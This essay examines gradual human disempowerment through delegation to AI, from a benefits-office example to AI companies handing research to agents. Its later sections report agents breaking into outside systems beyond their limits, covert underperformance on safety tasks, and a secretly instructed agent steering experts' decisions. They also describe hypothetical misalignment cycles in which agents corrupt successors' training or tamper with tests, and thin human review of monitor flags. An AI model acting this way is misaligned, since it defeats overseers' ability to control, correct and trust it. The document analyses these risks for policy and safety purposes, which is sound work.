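In this story, people can become dependent without anyone being foolish, because each person who hands over a decision gets a better result, and the dependence comes from all of those choices together. When Joy put a related scenario, in which people merge with robots, to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That is only partly reassuring, because Kaczynski also thought people would get used to each change, and that they would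 lose control that way.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that people must either keep the whole system or turn all of it off. A modern city would suffer badly without electricity, but its residents can still replace a coal plant with wind turbines, or one supplier with another. People who depend on a technology lose control of it only if they can no longer change it piece by piece. Kaczynski would answer that the system will be too complex for them to know which piece to change. That is possible, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

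### Do institutions serve people because they need them?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest modern version of the drift argument, describing how people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of risk as involving many agents and having no single defining event, so there may be no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

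Institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions also serve people because they depend on people, and that this is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far. Companies grow and sell coffee because customers can pay for it, and most customers can pay because an employer needs their work. About 60% of US economic output goes to paying for labour. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

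Norway is a counterexample, since it found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. Retired people are another, because many governments treat them generously even though they no longer work. Both cases suggest that votes and established institutions can protect people whose labour nobody needs.

Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these protections still rely on other people's work. Norwegian judges and police officers are human, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old. We have no example of a society in which almost nobody's work matters, so history can't settle the question. The need for people's work is plausibly one important source of their influence, but that doesn't show that the other sources would fail without it.

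### Will AI remove the need?

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may eventually do both, and compete with people at almost all mental work. In what they call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but make few of the decisions that shape the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford food, land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

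Delegation could become impossible to reverse even while wages are rising. In a simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise while machines take over the early tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. If the real economy behaved like this, workers would get no warning from falling wages until they had lost much of their bargaining power.

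In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower change, because they argue that organisations adopt a powerful technology only as fast as they can change their habits, rules and buildings. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign the whole factory around them. Similarly, a benefits office would have to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and satisfy its lawyers before it let software pay claims.

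Slow adoption would give people more time to find faults and change course, which is a strong objection to forecasts that put human disempowerment only a few years away. The evidence on speed is mixed. The AI Security Institute's count of servers that let agents make payments shows that the tools can spread quickly, but it doesn't show that offices are handing over decisions at the same rate.

A slow change can also be hard to reverse. Once factory owners had rebuilt around electric motors, they could hardly have gone back to steam engines and drive shafts. They had no reason to want to, but an office that spends twenty years rebuilding itself around software could find it just as hard to abandon a system it regrets.

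### Does competition reward those who delegate most?

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to lose business to firms without it. AI can decide faster than people, work all night and run in many copies. Employers also pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, and few similar ones apply to software. States face similar pressure if their rivals use AI for defence and economic planning. Firms and students may also stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, which would create dependence on AI before it is good enough to do the work.

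Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They add that people can control AI without approving each action, for example through audits, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. Driverless cars offer some support. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the service the following year.

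Whether competition favours keeping human review can depend on who pays for the AI's mistakes. Suppose a firm's AI makes a mistake in 2% of decisions, each mistake does £1,000 of damage, and a human review costs £8 and catches half of the mistakes. Review prevents £10 of damage per decision on average. If the firm has to pay for all of the damage, review leaves it £2 better off per decision, and a competitor that skips review will do worse. If customers or strangers bear half of the damage, review prevents only £5 of the firm's own losses, so a competitor gains £3 per decision by dropping it.

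Whether competition discourages oversight therefore depends a good deal on who bears the consequences of mistakes. Cruise faced consequences because its accident was public and a regulator could act. A family wrongly refused housing benefit has no comparable way to hold the office to account. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that regulation, as well as the market, has a part in keeping people in control.

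Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects to talk of unstoppable pressure. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she complained that policymakers treat AI like the weather, which they can prepare for but not change. She said that people build AI and have options, including not building it. She thinks a small group makes most of these choices and benefits from the belief that AI is inevitable, because that belief discourages everyone else from trying to influence those choices.

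Dignum is right that a trend can't be presumed unstoppable, and Kulveit and colleagues also say that people can still intervene. But they may only be able to do so together. If one firm keeps its reviewers and loses its customers, the industry still ends up with fewer reviewers. Changing the outcome would take a rule that binds all the firms, or an agreement they trust each other to keep.

### Do the changes reinforce each other?

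Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can spread harm as well as correct it. A healthy state might correct a harmful economy, and public opinion might correct the state, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. A company that replaced its workers with AI could likewise spend part of the savings on lobbying against limits on AI.

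Culture may also become less tied to people's interests. Ideas have always needed human followers, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves, those ideas could survive even if they harm people. People may become attached to AI companions and then oppose rules that would restrict those companions.

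Attempts to fix a problem in one part of society can move it to another. If AI puts most people out of work, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. This would relieve poverty, but citizens would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the whole process, and expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps.

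Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People notice what is happening to them, interpret it and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because Europe, China and the United States have different institutions and are already adopting AI at different speeds.

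Society may well resist delegating decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance mainly to suggest that AI-run surveillance and policing could suppress it. A country that kept its trained officials could also help another to rebuild. But if the countries that delegate most become the richest and best armed, the others may find it hard to hold out.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than they seem. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters won limits on how studios could use AI, but a strike works only while employers need the strikers. If the first premise of the disempowerment argument is right, people's power to resist declines once AI can do their work, which is a reason to settle the terms of delegation early, while people can still resist.

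### What the benefits office needs to take its authority back

It is easier to judge whether one office could reverse its delegation than whether a whole civilisation could. To take authority back from its software, a benefits office needs skill, information, the legal right to do so, money, time, and enough power to overcome people who prefer the current arrangement.

| | What the office needs | How it could lose it |
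|---|---|---|
| Skill | Enough people who can work out a claim unaided | Trained officers leave and nobody replaces them |
| Information | Records that reveal a fault and show whom it affected | The software stores its answers but not the facts behind them |
| Legal right | A law and a contract that allow it to stop | It signs a ten-year contract with no way out |
| Cost | Money and time to handle claims another way | It spends the saved salaries on something else |
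| Power | More support than the people who gain from the software | Suppliers, budget officials and satisfied claimants all oppose a change |

Losing any one of these five can be enough to block a reversal. If each had an independent 80% chance of being in place when the office needed it, all five would be in place only about 33% of the time. In practice they overlap. For example, money can buy skill, and a court order can overcome a reluctant supplier. Even so, an office that tests only the off switch learns little about whether it could reverse the delegation.

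Suppose the office switches the software off with two trained officers left. At 24 minutes per claim, they can decide 200 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each week. If the office needs six months to hire and train eight more officers, about 20,800 claims will be waiting by then. Many of the households waiting could lose their homes, which makes this a small-scale version of Kaczynski's "suicide". To avoid that, the head of the office might reasonably decide to leave the software running even though it is faulty.

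Taking back part of the authority would be much easier. If the fault affects only the 20 claimants a week who earn wages in cash, the two officers can decide those claims in eight hours. But the office can do this only if its records show which claims are affected. If the software recorded only "income not proven", nobody could tell a cash earner from someone who forgot to send a payslip, and the officers would have to reread every such refusal.

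The legal right to return decisions to humans can become unusable even if no one repeals it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that laws written with AI's help could become too complex for people to use without it. A legislature that knows software will calculate every benefit award might adopt a formula with 300 variables, perhaps to make benefits fairer. The benefits office could still lawfully go back to human officers, but none of them could apply the law by hand.

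The people who gain from a system may be the hardest obstacle to reversing it, and some of them will have good reasons to keep it. Most of the office's claimants get a correct answer on the day they apply and would hate to wait a month again. Jedlička imagines that employees, suppliers and investors who depend on AI could become a political bloc that defends it. This is in slight tension with his criticism that the gradual scenarios neglect feedback in the other direction. The claimants the office wrongly refuses are few, poor and unlikely to know each other, so they would have trouble winning even if they were entirely right.

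Institutions can prepare for some of this. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such preparations by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against the initial harm, or remedy what follows, and it lists loss of control to AI decision-makers among the risks to prepare for. In the virtuous version of the handover, reserving refusals for officers avoids some harm, and the random checks defend against more. As a remedy, the office could set aside a fund to pay claimants a provisional sum whenever the software is off, which would make switching it off far less frightening, though it wouldn't make the software more accurate.

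Societies have often adapted to dangerous technologies. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrian road collisions in the United Kingdom, which rose and later fell, helped by speed limits and safety campaigns. Those campaigns relied on deaths that were easy to count, but when an office loses the ability to work without its software, there is nothing to count until the software fails.

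### Who gains the authority

Authority that seems to pass to a machine may instead pass to whoever controls it, as with the fraud threshold. Kaczynski also wrote that if people keep control of the machines, a tiny elite will control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. Joy quoted this part of the passage too, though it has attracted less attention than the part about machines.

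Suppose one supplier sells the same claims software to 300 benefits offices that used to employ ten officers each. Those 3,000 officers had differing opinions, which limited the effect of any one person's prejudice or mistake. If the supplier can change the fraud threshold in a routine update, a few of its staff can alter who gets investigated in all 300 offices overnight. Each office may have made a sensible purchase, and none intended to concentrate power.

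Whether delegation can be reversed depends on who is trying to reverse it. A supplier can change its software in an afternoon, but an office that uses the software may need a year to replace it, and a claimant can't replace it at all. The assurance that "humans can always switch it off" is therefore incomplete without specifying which humans, because a few people can have firm control of a system while nearly everyone it affects has none.

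Replacing officers with software also removes people who might refuse or leak an improper order, so a minister who wanted to deny benefits to political opponents might need only the supplier's help. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about armies and police forces, whose ability to refuse orders has sometimes protected people from their own government.

The owners may not keep this authority forever. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's observation that English landowners were rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but then declined relative to entrepreneurs. Owners who let AI make their investment decisions could lose real authority, as the benefits officers did. But for people who own no shares in the supplier, the more immediate danger is that the owners keep their authority.

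### How experts rate the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI for the five years to 2030. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

Loss of human agency was one of the 24 risks but, unlike concentration of power, it did not make the top five for severity or for the experts' own concerns. Experts gave concentration of power an average severity of 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49, and 23.5% named it among their three greatest concerns. On average, they estimated an 18% chance that it would cause a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments did nothing new (95% confidence interval 12 to 25%), and an 11% chance if organisations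 and governments took cost-effective precautions. Even with precautions, the estimate was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including loss of human agency.

A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to civilisation such as lasting authoritarian rule. The world could recover from a $100 billion loss, so the 18% is not the probability that people permanently lose control. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, and five years is a short period for judging a process that may take decades. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the AI researcher Andrew Critch has estimated a chance of about 50%, over a longer period, that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result, but that is one person's judgement.

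Overreliance on AI, the risk most like what happened to the benefits officers, ranked 20th for severity but eighth for concern. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may have been thinking of vivid risks outside their own field, or of harms that the severity scale didn't capture well. Both are possible. A scale based on deaths, money and damaged institutions would give a low score to an office that had lost its trained staff but still had working software, even though it had already lost most of its ability to cope with a failure.

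## The handoff of AI research to AI agents

AI companies are going through a handover like the benefits office's, but the work they are delegating is the development of better AI. Pistillo and colleagues use "handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all these companies' AI research and development to AI agents, including reviewing the work and making decisions about it. Handoff would be complete once agents developed their own successors without humans directing, carrying out, reviewing or authorising any of the work.

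Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It adds that a system able to design its own successor does not exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

### Who does the work, the checking and the deciding

Almost all of Pistillo and colleagues' figures come from the companies, which publish what they like and choose their own measures.

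Companies have gone furthest in handing off execution, which includes writing code, preparing training data and running experiments. Anthropic said in its November 2026 announcement of new models that Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase. Earlier in the year the figure was 80%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In a September study of its own research, Anthropic counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time. OpenAI reported in November that its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures measure how much work agents do, but a person may still have decided what every line of code was for, and some of the agents' effort may have achieved nothing.

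Agents also do most of the reviewing. Anthropic's August risk report and its September study together imply the following weekly figures for its most-used internal platform:

| | Transcripts of agent activity per week |
|---|---|
| Total | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by AI monitors | About 100,000 |
| Read by a person | About 50 |

People therefore read at most one transcript in a million. In March, OpenAI published figures implying that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' coding sessions went to human review.

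The monitors are supposed to pass on the most worrying cases, so these proportions are less alarming than they sound. People also could not read all 50 million transcripts a week, which at five minutes each would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. Nobody has published how many of the serious problems appear in the 50 transcripts that people do read, which would be more useful to know than the proportions. Pistillo and colleagues have tested both companies' monitors from outside by planting faults, but they know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers. Anthropic said it had not extensively evaluated its human review step.

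Decision-making is the least advanced component. It includes setting directions, such as which questions to study and which experiments to run. It also includes authorising steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as starting a costly training run, releasing a model or relaxing the monitoring of agents. Agents have begun to set some directions. In one Anthropic project, they designed every experiment and people set only the overall direction. Senior staff and safety committees still authorise the major steps.

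### Does "leads" mean "decides"?

In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues go further and claim that companies are increasingly handing off high-level decisions to AI, such as safety assessments and deployment decisions. Their evidence is that Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research, up from under 1% in February.

The 26% figure does not support that claim, because people still supervise and approve the work that AI "leads" on Epoch AI's scale. In a footnote, Pistillo and colleagues infer only that people plausibly no longer have to make the "granular" decisions along the way, and those are not high-level decisions. They also quote Anthropic's statement that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the research the company measured. Their claim that agents *may soon* take over major decisions is reasonable, but they have no figure showing that agents have begun to do so.

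They also write that companies expect complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. Their sources include a newsletter by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who gave about a 60% chance that AI would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, and OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A personal forecast and a research target are weaker than a company's expectation, and neither is a plan to let agents approve releases. A company could have an agent that can run its research and still require a person to approve releases.

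The definition of handoff has also broadened. In Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), it meant people handing over "significant decision-making power" to AI systems. By November it also included writing code. Under the May definition, handoff would have barely started, and most of the striking figures would describe preparation for it.

People can approve a decision without having much influence over it, though. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which experts made research decisions with the help of an AI agent that had a secret instruction to favour one option. The experts chose that option 86% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues don't say how many would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the effect is unclear. But if it is large, agents could have most of the real authority over what a company studies even when staff approve every experiment, and the companies'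 figures aren't enough to rule this out.

### Amdahl's law and the cost of waiting for people

Part of the pressure to remove people comes from simple arithmetic. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

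times faster. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the new bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic also reported in October that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session, the agent would work for 20 minutes and wait for 80. An infinitely fast model would shorten the session only to 80 minutes, making it 1.25 times faster. Eliminating the wait entirely, without speeding up the agent, would shorten it to 20 minutes, making it five times faster.

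The gains also grow as less human time remains:

| Minutes spent waiting | Length of session | Speed-up so far | Gain from the latest cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 1 | |
| 60 | 80 | 1.25 | 25% |
| 40 | 60 | 1.67 | 33% |
| 20 | 40 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 100% |

Each cut saves 20 minutes, but the first makes the session 25% faster and the last doubles its speed. A company that removes human checks in order of convenience will therefore be most tempted to remove the last one, which it may have kept because it mattered most.

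Making each session five times faster would not make research five times faster. A researcher may run several sessions at once, so little time is lost if one waits for her while she works on another. Experiments also need computing power, which may run out first. And sometimes a person notices during the wait that the agent has misunderstood the question. If removing the wait lets the agent spend a day on the wrong problem, the company has lost time.

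Competition adds to the pressure to delegate research to AI agents. Anthropic has written that once models help build their successors, an early advantage could compound into a lasting lead. A company that believes this will find it hard to keep a slow human check that its rivals have dropped.

### How much faster is AI research going?

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main measurement, which is that benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power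 did not explain the rise. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly to AI assisting people rather than agents working alone.

METR thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But the figure could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

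Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

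In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be right. By Amdahl's formula, if about 55% of the research process became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the whole process would go twice as fast. In an online discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa, a commenter made a similar point about code. If half of the work isn't coding and can't go any faster, improvements in coding can at most double the output.

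Researchers disagree about how much more productive individual researchers must become to double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then observing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this far too high and guesses that making researchers' labour about five times faster would be enough.

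This matters because Anthropic has set itself a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors on their own.)

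Anthropic's assessment changed quickly. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of a small and poorly framed staff survey. In August, Anthropic still believed its models had not reached the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, thought in early November that they had. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this on "what we expect from future models" and not on observations of current ones.

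The best evidence against an imminent takeoff comes from tasks whose results are hard to check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, who graded the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases is a very small sample, and newer models have come out since the summer. But the result fits McCandlish's summary of METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

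Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that experts at an earlier workshop on the subject disagreed about how likely highly automated AI research was. Some forecasts have already proved too low. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A twofold speed-up is therefore likely enough to plan for, but it would not show that progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about that.

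### AI agents in safety research

The strongest reason to hand research to agents is that safety research may otherwise fall behind. Few people do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If agents double the speed of capabilities research while people do safety research without them, safety research falls further behind every month.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this argument in a series of essays in 2025. He hopes for a period in which AI systems are capable enough to contribute much to safety but not yet able to overpower people. He argues that society should use their labour heavily during that period, because it may be short. On this view, refusing to delegate safety research is itself dangerous, since other developers will keep delegating capabilities research.

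Carlsmith also says the plan could fail if the agents sabotage the work, or if even honest agents produce research that nobody can evaluate. Some alignment research is easy to check because it produces a number, such as how often a monitor catches planted faults. Other work consists of arguments about how a much more capable system would behave, and experts already disagree about such arguments when people write them. Carlsmith therefore expects agents to help first with experiments, which might help people judge the more conceptual work.

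Part of this handoff has begun. Anthropic researchers have reported on autonomous agents that propose ideas for alignment research and pursue them. But OpenAI has reported on covert underperformance in safety research tasks, which Pistillo and colleagues cite as an example of the threats companies need to detect. An agent that deliberately does poor safety work is especially dangerous because the company may not realise it still has a problem to solve.

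Agents also may not help safety research as much as capabilities research. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor writes that nobody yet knows whether safety research and defensive technology would keep pace with dangerous capabilities. Capabilities research often has a score that agents can try to raise, and agents are best at that kind of task. A company that delegates both kinds of research equally might therefore still widen the gap between capabilities and safety.

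### Agents that shape their successors

The main argument against handoff is that a misaligned agent, one with goals its developers did not intend, could pass its misalignment on to its successors. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". A company unknowingly gives research work to a misaligned agent. The agent influences the next model's training, for example by corrupting its data, or tampers with the tests that would reveal a problem. The company then uses that more capable model to help develop the one after it.

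In a misalignment cycle, each new generation of AI would pass on faults to the next, whereas in most technologies a new version gives engineers a chance to repair the faults of the old one. Suppose each generation had a 3% chance of acquiring a serious hidden fault that all later generations inherited. After ten generations, the chance that the newest model had such a fault would be about 26%. If agents halved the time between generations, the company would reach that point in half the time and have half as long to test each model.

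For the cycle to work, the company has to miss the original fault, the agent has to have enough access to training or testing, and the fault has to survive into the successor. There is some evidence that a company could miss the fault. In August 2026, Anthropic researchers described a model they had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish it from models in ordinary use. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested. On access, METR wrote in May that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though that is far short of controlling a training run. Pistillo and colleagues give no example of an agent that has corrupted its successor.

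The cycle is therefore a plausible danger, but there is no known case of it. The lack of cases is weak reassurance, because a successful cycle would be hard to detect. The danger is mainly a reason not to let the same agents do the research, test the results and approve the next step. A company could block one route to the cycle by keeping testing separate, under people who could do some of it themselves, even if agents wrote all its code.

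People who work on AI disagree about where delegation should end. *Being Against Handoverism*, a survey of this dispute by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as TheZvi, uses "handoverism" to mean planning to let AI systems take charge. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, denies that this is the industry's silent consensus. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, but thinks this will fail on the current path unless capabilities grow more slowly. Mowshowitz replies that nobody has a stable plan for controlling superintelligent systems, so the only real alternative to handing over control is not to build them. His argument concerns systems far more capable than today's, and it doesn't show that delegating coding in 2026 leads inevitably to surrendering all control. But it does leave companies with the burden of explaining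 where they would stop.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In 2026, agents from all the leading AI companies acted outside the limits their developers had set, in some cases breaking into other companies' systems or interfering with government websites. Pistillo and colleagues classify these incidents as "bounded" losses of control, meaning people could contain them, though possibly at great cost. All began with agents the AI companies were using or testing internally.

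In one case, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at it three minutes later. But the run continued for another two and a half hours, and the agent could have done a great deal in that time. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. At Anthropic's usual 50 transcripts a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to read, although the company would presumably assign more people to the job.

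The incidents are good evidence that agents sometimes exceed their authority and that internal use is not automatically safe. They are weaker evidence about misalignment cycles, because an agent can break into a computer to complete its assigned task without having a goal of influencing its successor.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Amodei's own company was then undergoing the acceleration that METR measured.

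That autumn, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the main training of its next one from November to at least January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had let the company move staff into security and fix more than 18,000 security issues. If a six-week delay exposed that much neglected work, the company had probably been moving faster than its security could support.

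Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of later models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and argues that the risks depend on the choices of those who build AI and of the societies that govern it.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the promise wholly inadequate. If six more generations were enough to reach a dangerous level of capability, the 14-day waits would add only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop. The wait is indeed a loose limit. If each generation has to help build the next, a 14-day wait allows up to 26 generations a year, whereas a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six. But the 14-day wait would prevent the most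 extreme scenario, in which models improve each other within days. It also applies only to capabilities research, so Anthropic could use a new model for safety research during the first two weeks. The greater weakness is that Anthropic made the promise as an experiment and can end it.

### Is the handoff virtuous?

The handoff fits Wallach's idea of an inflection point fairly well, because agents already do most of the work but people still formally make the main decisions. Whether it is a virtuous one depends on the component.

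Delegating execution is probably better in expectation than refusing to. It speeds up useful research, including research on safety, and people can test much of the code. Having AI monitors read millions of transcripts is also better than leaving them unread. The case for delegating authorisation is much weaker. Nobody has published evidence that agents make better decisions than people about releasing a model or relaxing its oversight, and a mistake could spread to every later generation of models.

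The handoff clearly sustains itself, partly because researchers find agents helpful and keep using them, which is the kind of support the test counts. But companies also keep delegating because they fear their rivals will. That pressure doesn't count, because companies would feel it even if they thought the results were bad.

Anthropic's delays are an encouraging sign for correctability because they show that a company can still hold back its newest model. But Anthropic's older agents kept working throughout, so the delays did not test whether its researchers could manage without agents. Some companies have admitted that their teams may accept code they don't fully understand, which resembles the stage when the benefits office let six officers go.

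The handoff of AI research to AI agents is weakest in giving people a fair say. The public would share the consequences of a serious failure, but it learns about the handoff from voluntary reports, a redacted assessment and documents written for investors. Even inside the companies, 1,386 employees felt the need to sign an open statement in July about pacing frontier AI development.

The best time to secure human control over major decisions is while it slows development only slightly. Suppose a company takes 18 weeks to develop a model and its executives take another two to decide whether to release it. Dropping the human decision would shorten the cycle by only a tenth. If agents later cut development to two weeks, the same decision would take up half the cycle, and dropping it would double the company's speed. Executives who would hardly think of giving up that decision today might then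 have to defend it every month.

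## Rules and institutions that keep decisions in human hands

A company that has promised to keep people in charge of its major decisions can drop the promise when it becomes expensive. Laws, contracts and outside inspectors can make that harder. But many of the strictest measures are still proposals, and the European Union has postponed one of the most important laws.

### Limits on what machines may decide

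One approach is to match a machine's authority to the harm it could do. Liu and Xu propose three tiers:

- In low-risk routine work, such as entering data or answering simple customer questions, AI can decide by itself.
- In moderate-risk work, such as moderating online content, AI can propose decisions but people have to supervise it.
- In high-risk work, such as controlling a surgical robot, AI only assists and a person makes the final decision.

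They add that the person's decision has to take effect. If a doctor rejects a diagnosis, the system must let her change it and then use her version.

Tiers classify kinds of work, but the harm often depends on the individual case. A single tier for all housing claims would be too strict for approvals or too loose for refusals. Whoever assigns the tiers may also have a reason to choose a low one. The EU's AI Act partly avoids this second problem by listing high-risk uses in the law itself, including systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. A supplier can still claim an exemption if its product does only narrow or preparatory work, unless the product profiles people. Software that only separates complete claims from incomplete ones might qualify, but software that scores people for fraud risk would not.

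A list of decisions reserved for humans is more precise. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a standard list for AI companies could include starting an expensive training run, releasing a model, using a model as the basis for further development, and weakening the oversight of agents. It is unclear which of these decisions the companies have committed to keeping in human hands. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering human approval for "certain decisions", but has not said which ones.

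Companies can evade a list of decisions reserved for people by dividing a decision into smaller ones. If only people may approve training runs that cost $10 million or more, an agent could start ten runs at $1 million each. Agents may also ignore the list. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the filters companies use to block dangerous actions stop only what somebody has defined as dangerous, and that users can add exceptions. It would be safer to also prevent agents from carrying out these decisions on their own, for example by requiring a password that only two executives know.

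Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour the company wants the model to have, contains a more general limit. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows. But it considers giving them high-stakes power that nobody could revoke a much bigger step that calls for extreme caution, and it wants to avoid this for now wherever possible.

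This limit depends on reversibility rather than subject matter, so it could cover decisions that no list anticipated. But authority can become irrevocable even when no one granted it on those terms, as the benefits office found after its six officers left. "Wherever possible" also leaves Anthropic considerable discretion, and the company can rewrite the document.

Under the constitution, Claude should also refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, much as soldiers and officials have sometimes refused. If this worked, it would restore some of the protection lost when an office replaces its staff with software. But it would also rely on an AI system to judge which orders are legitimate, which is in tension with keeping decisions in human hands.

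### Duties to keep a person involved

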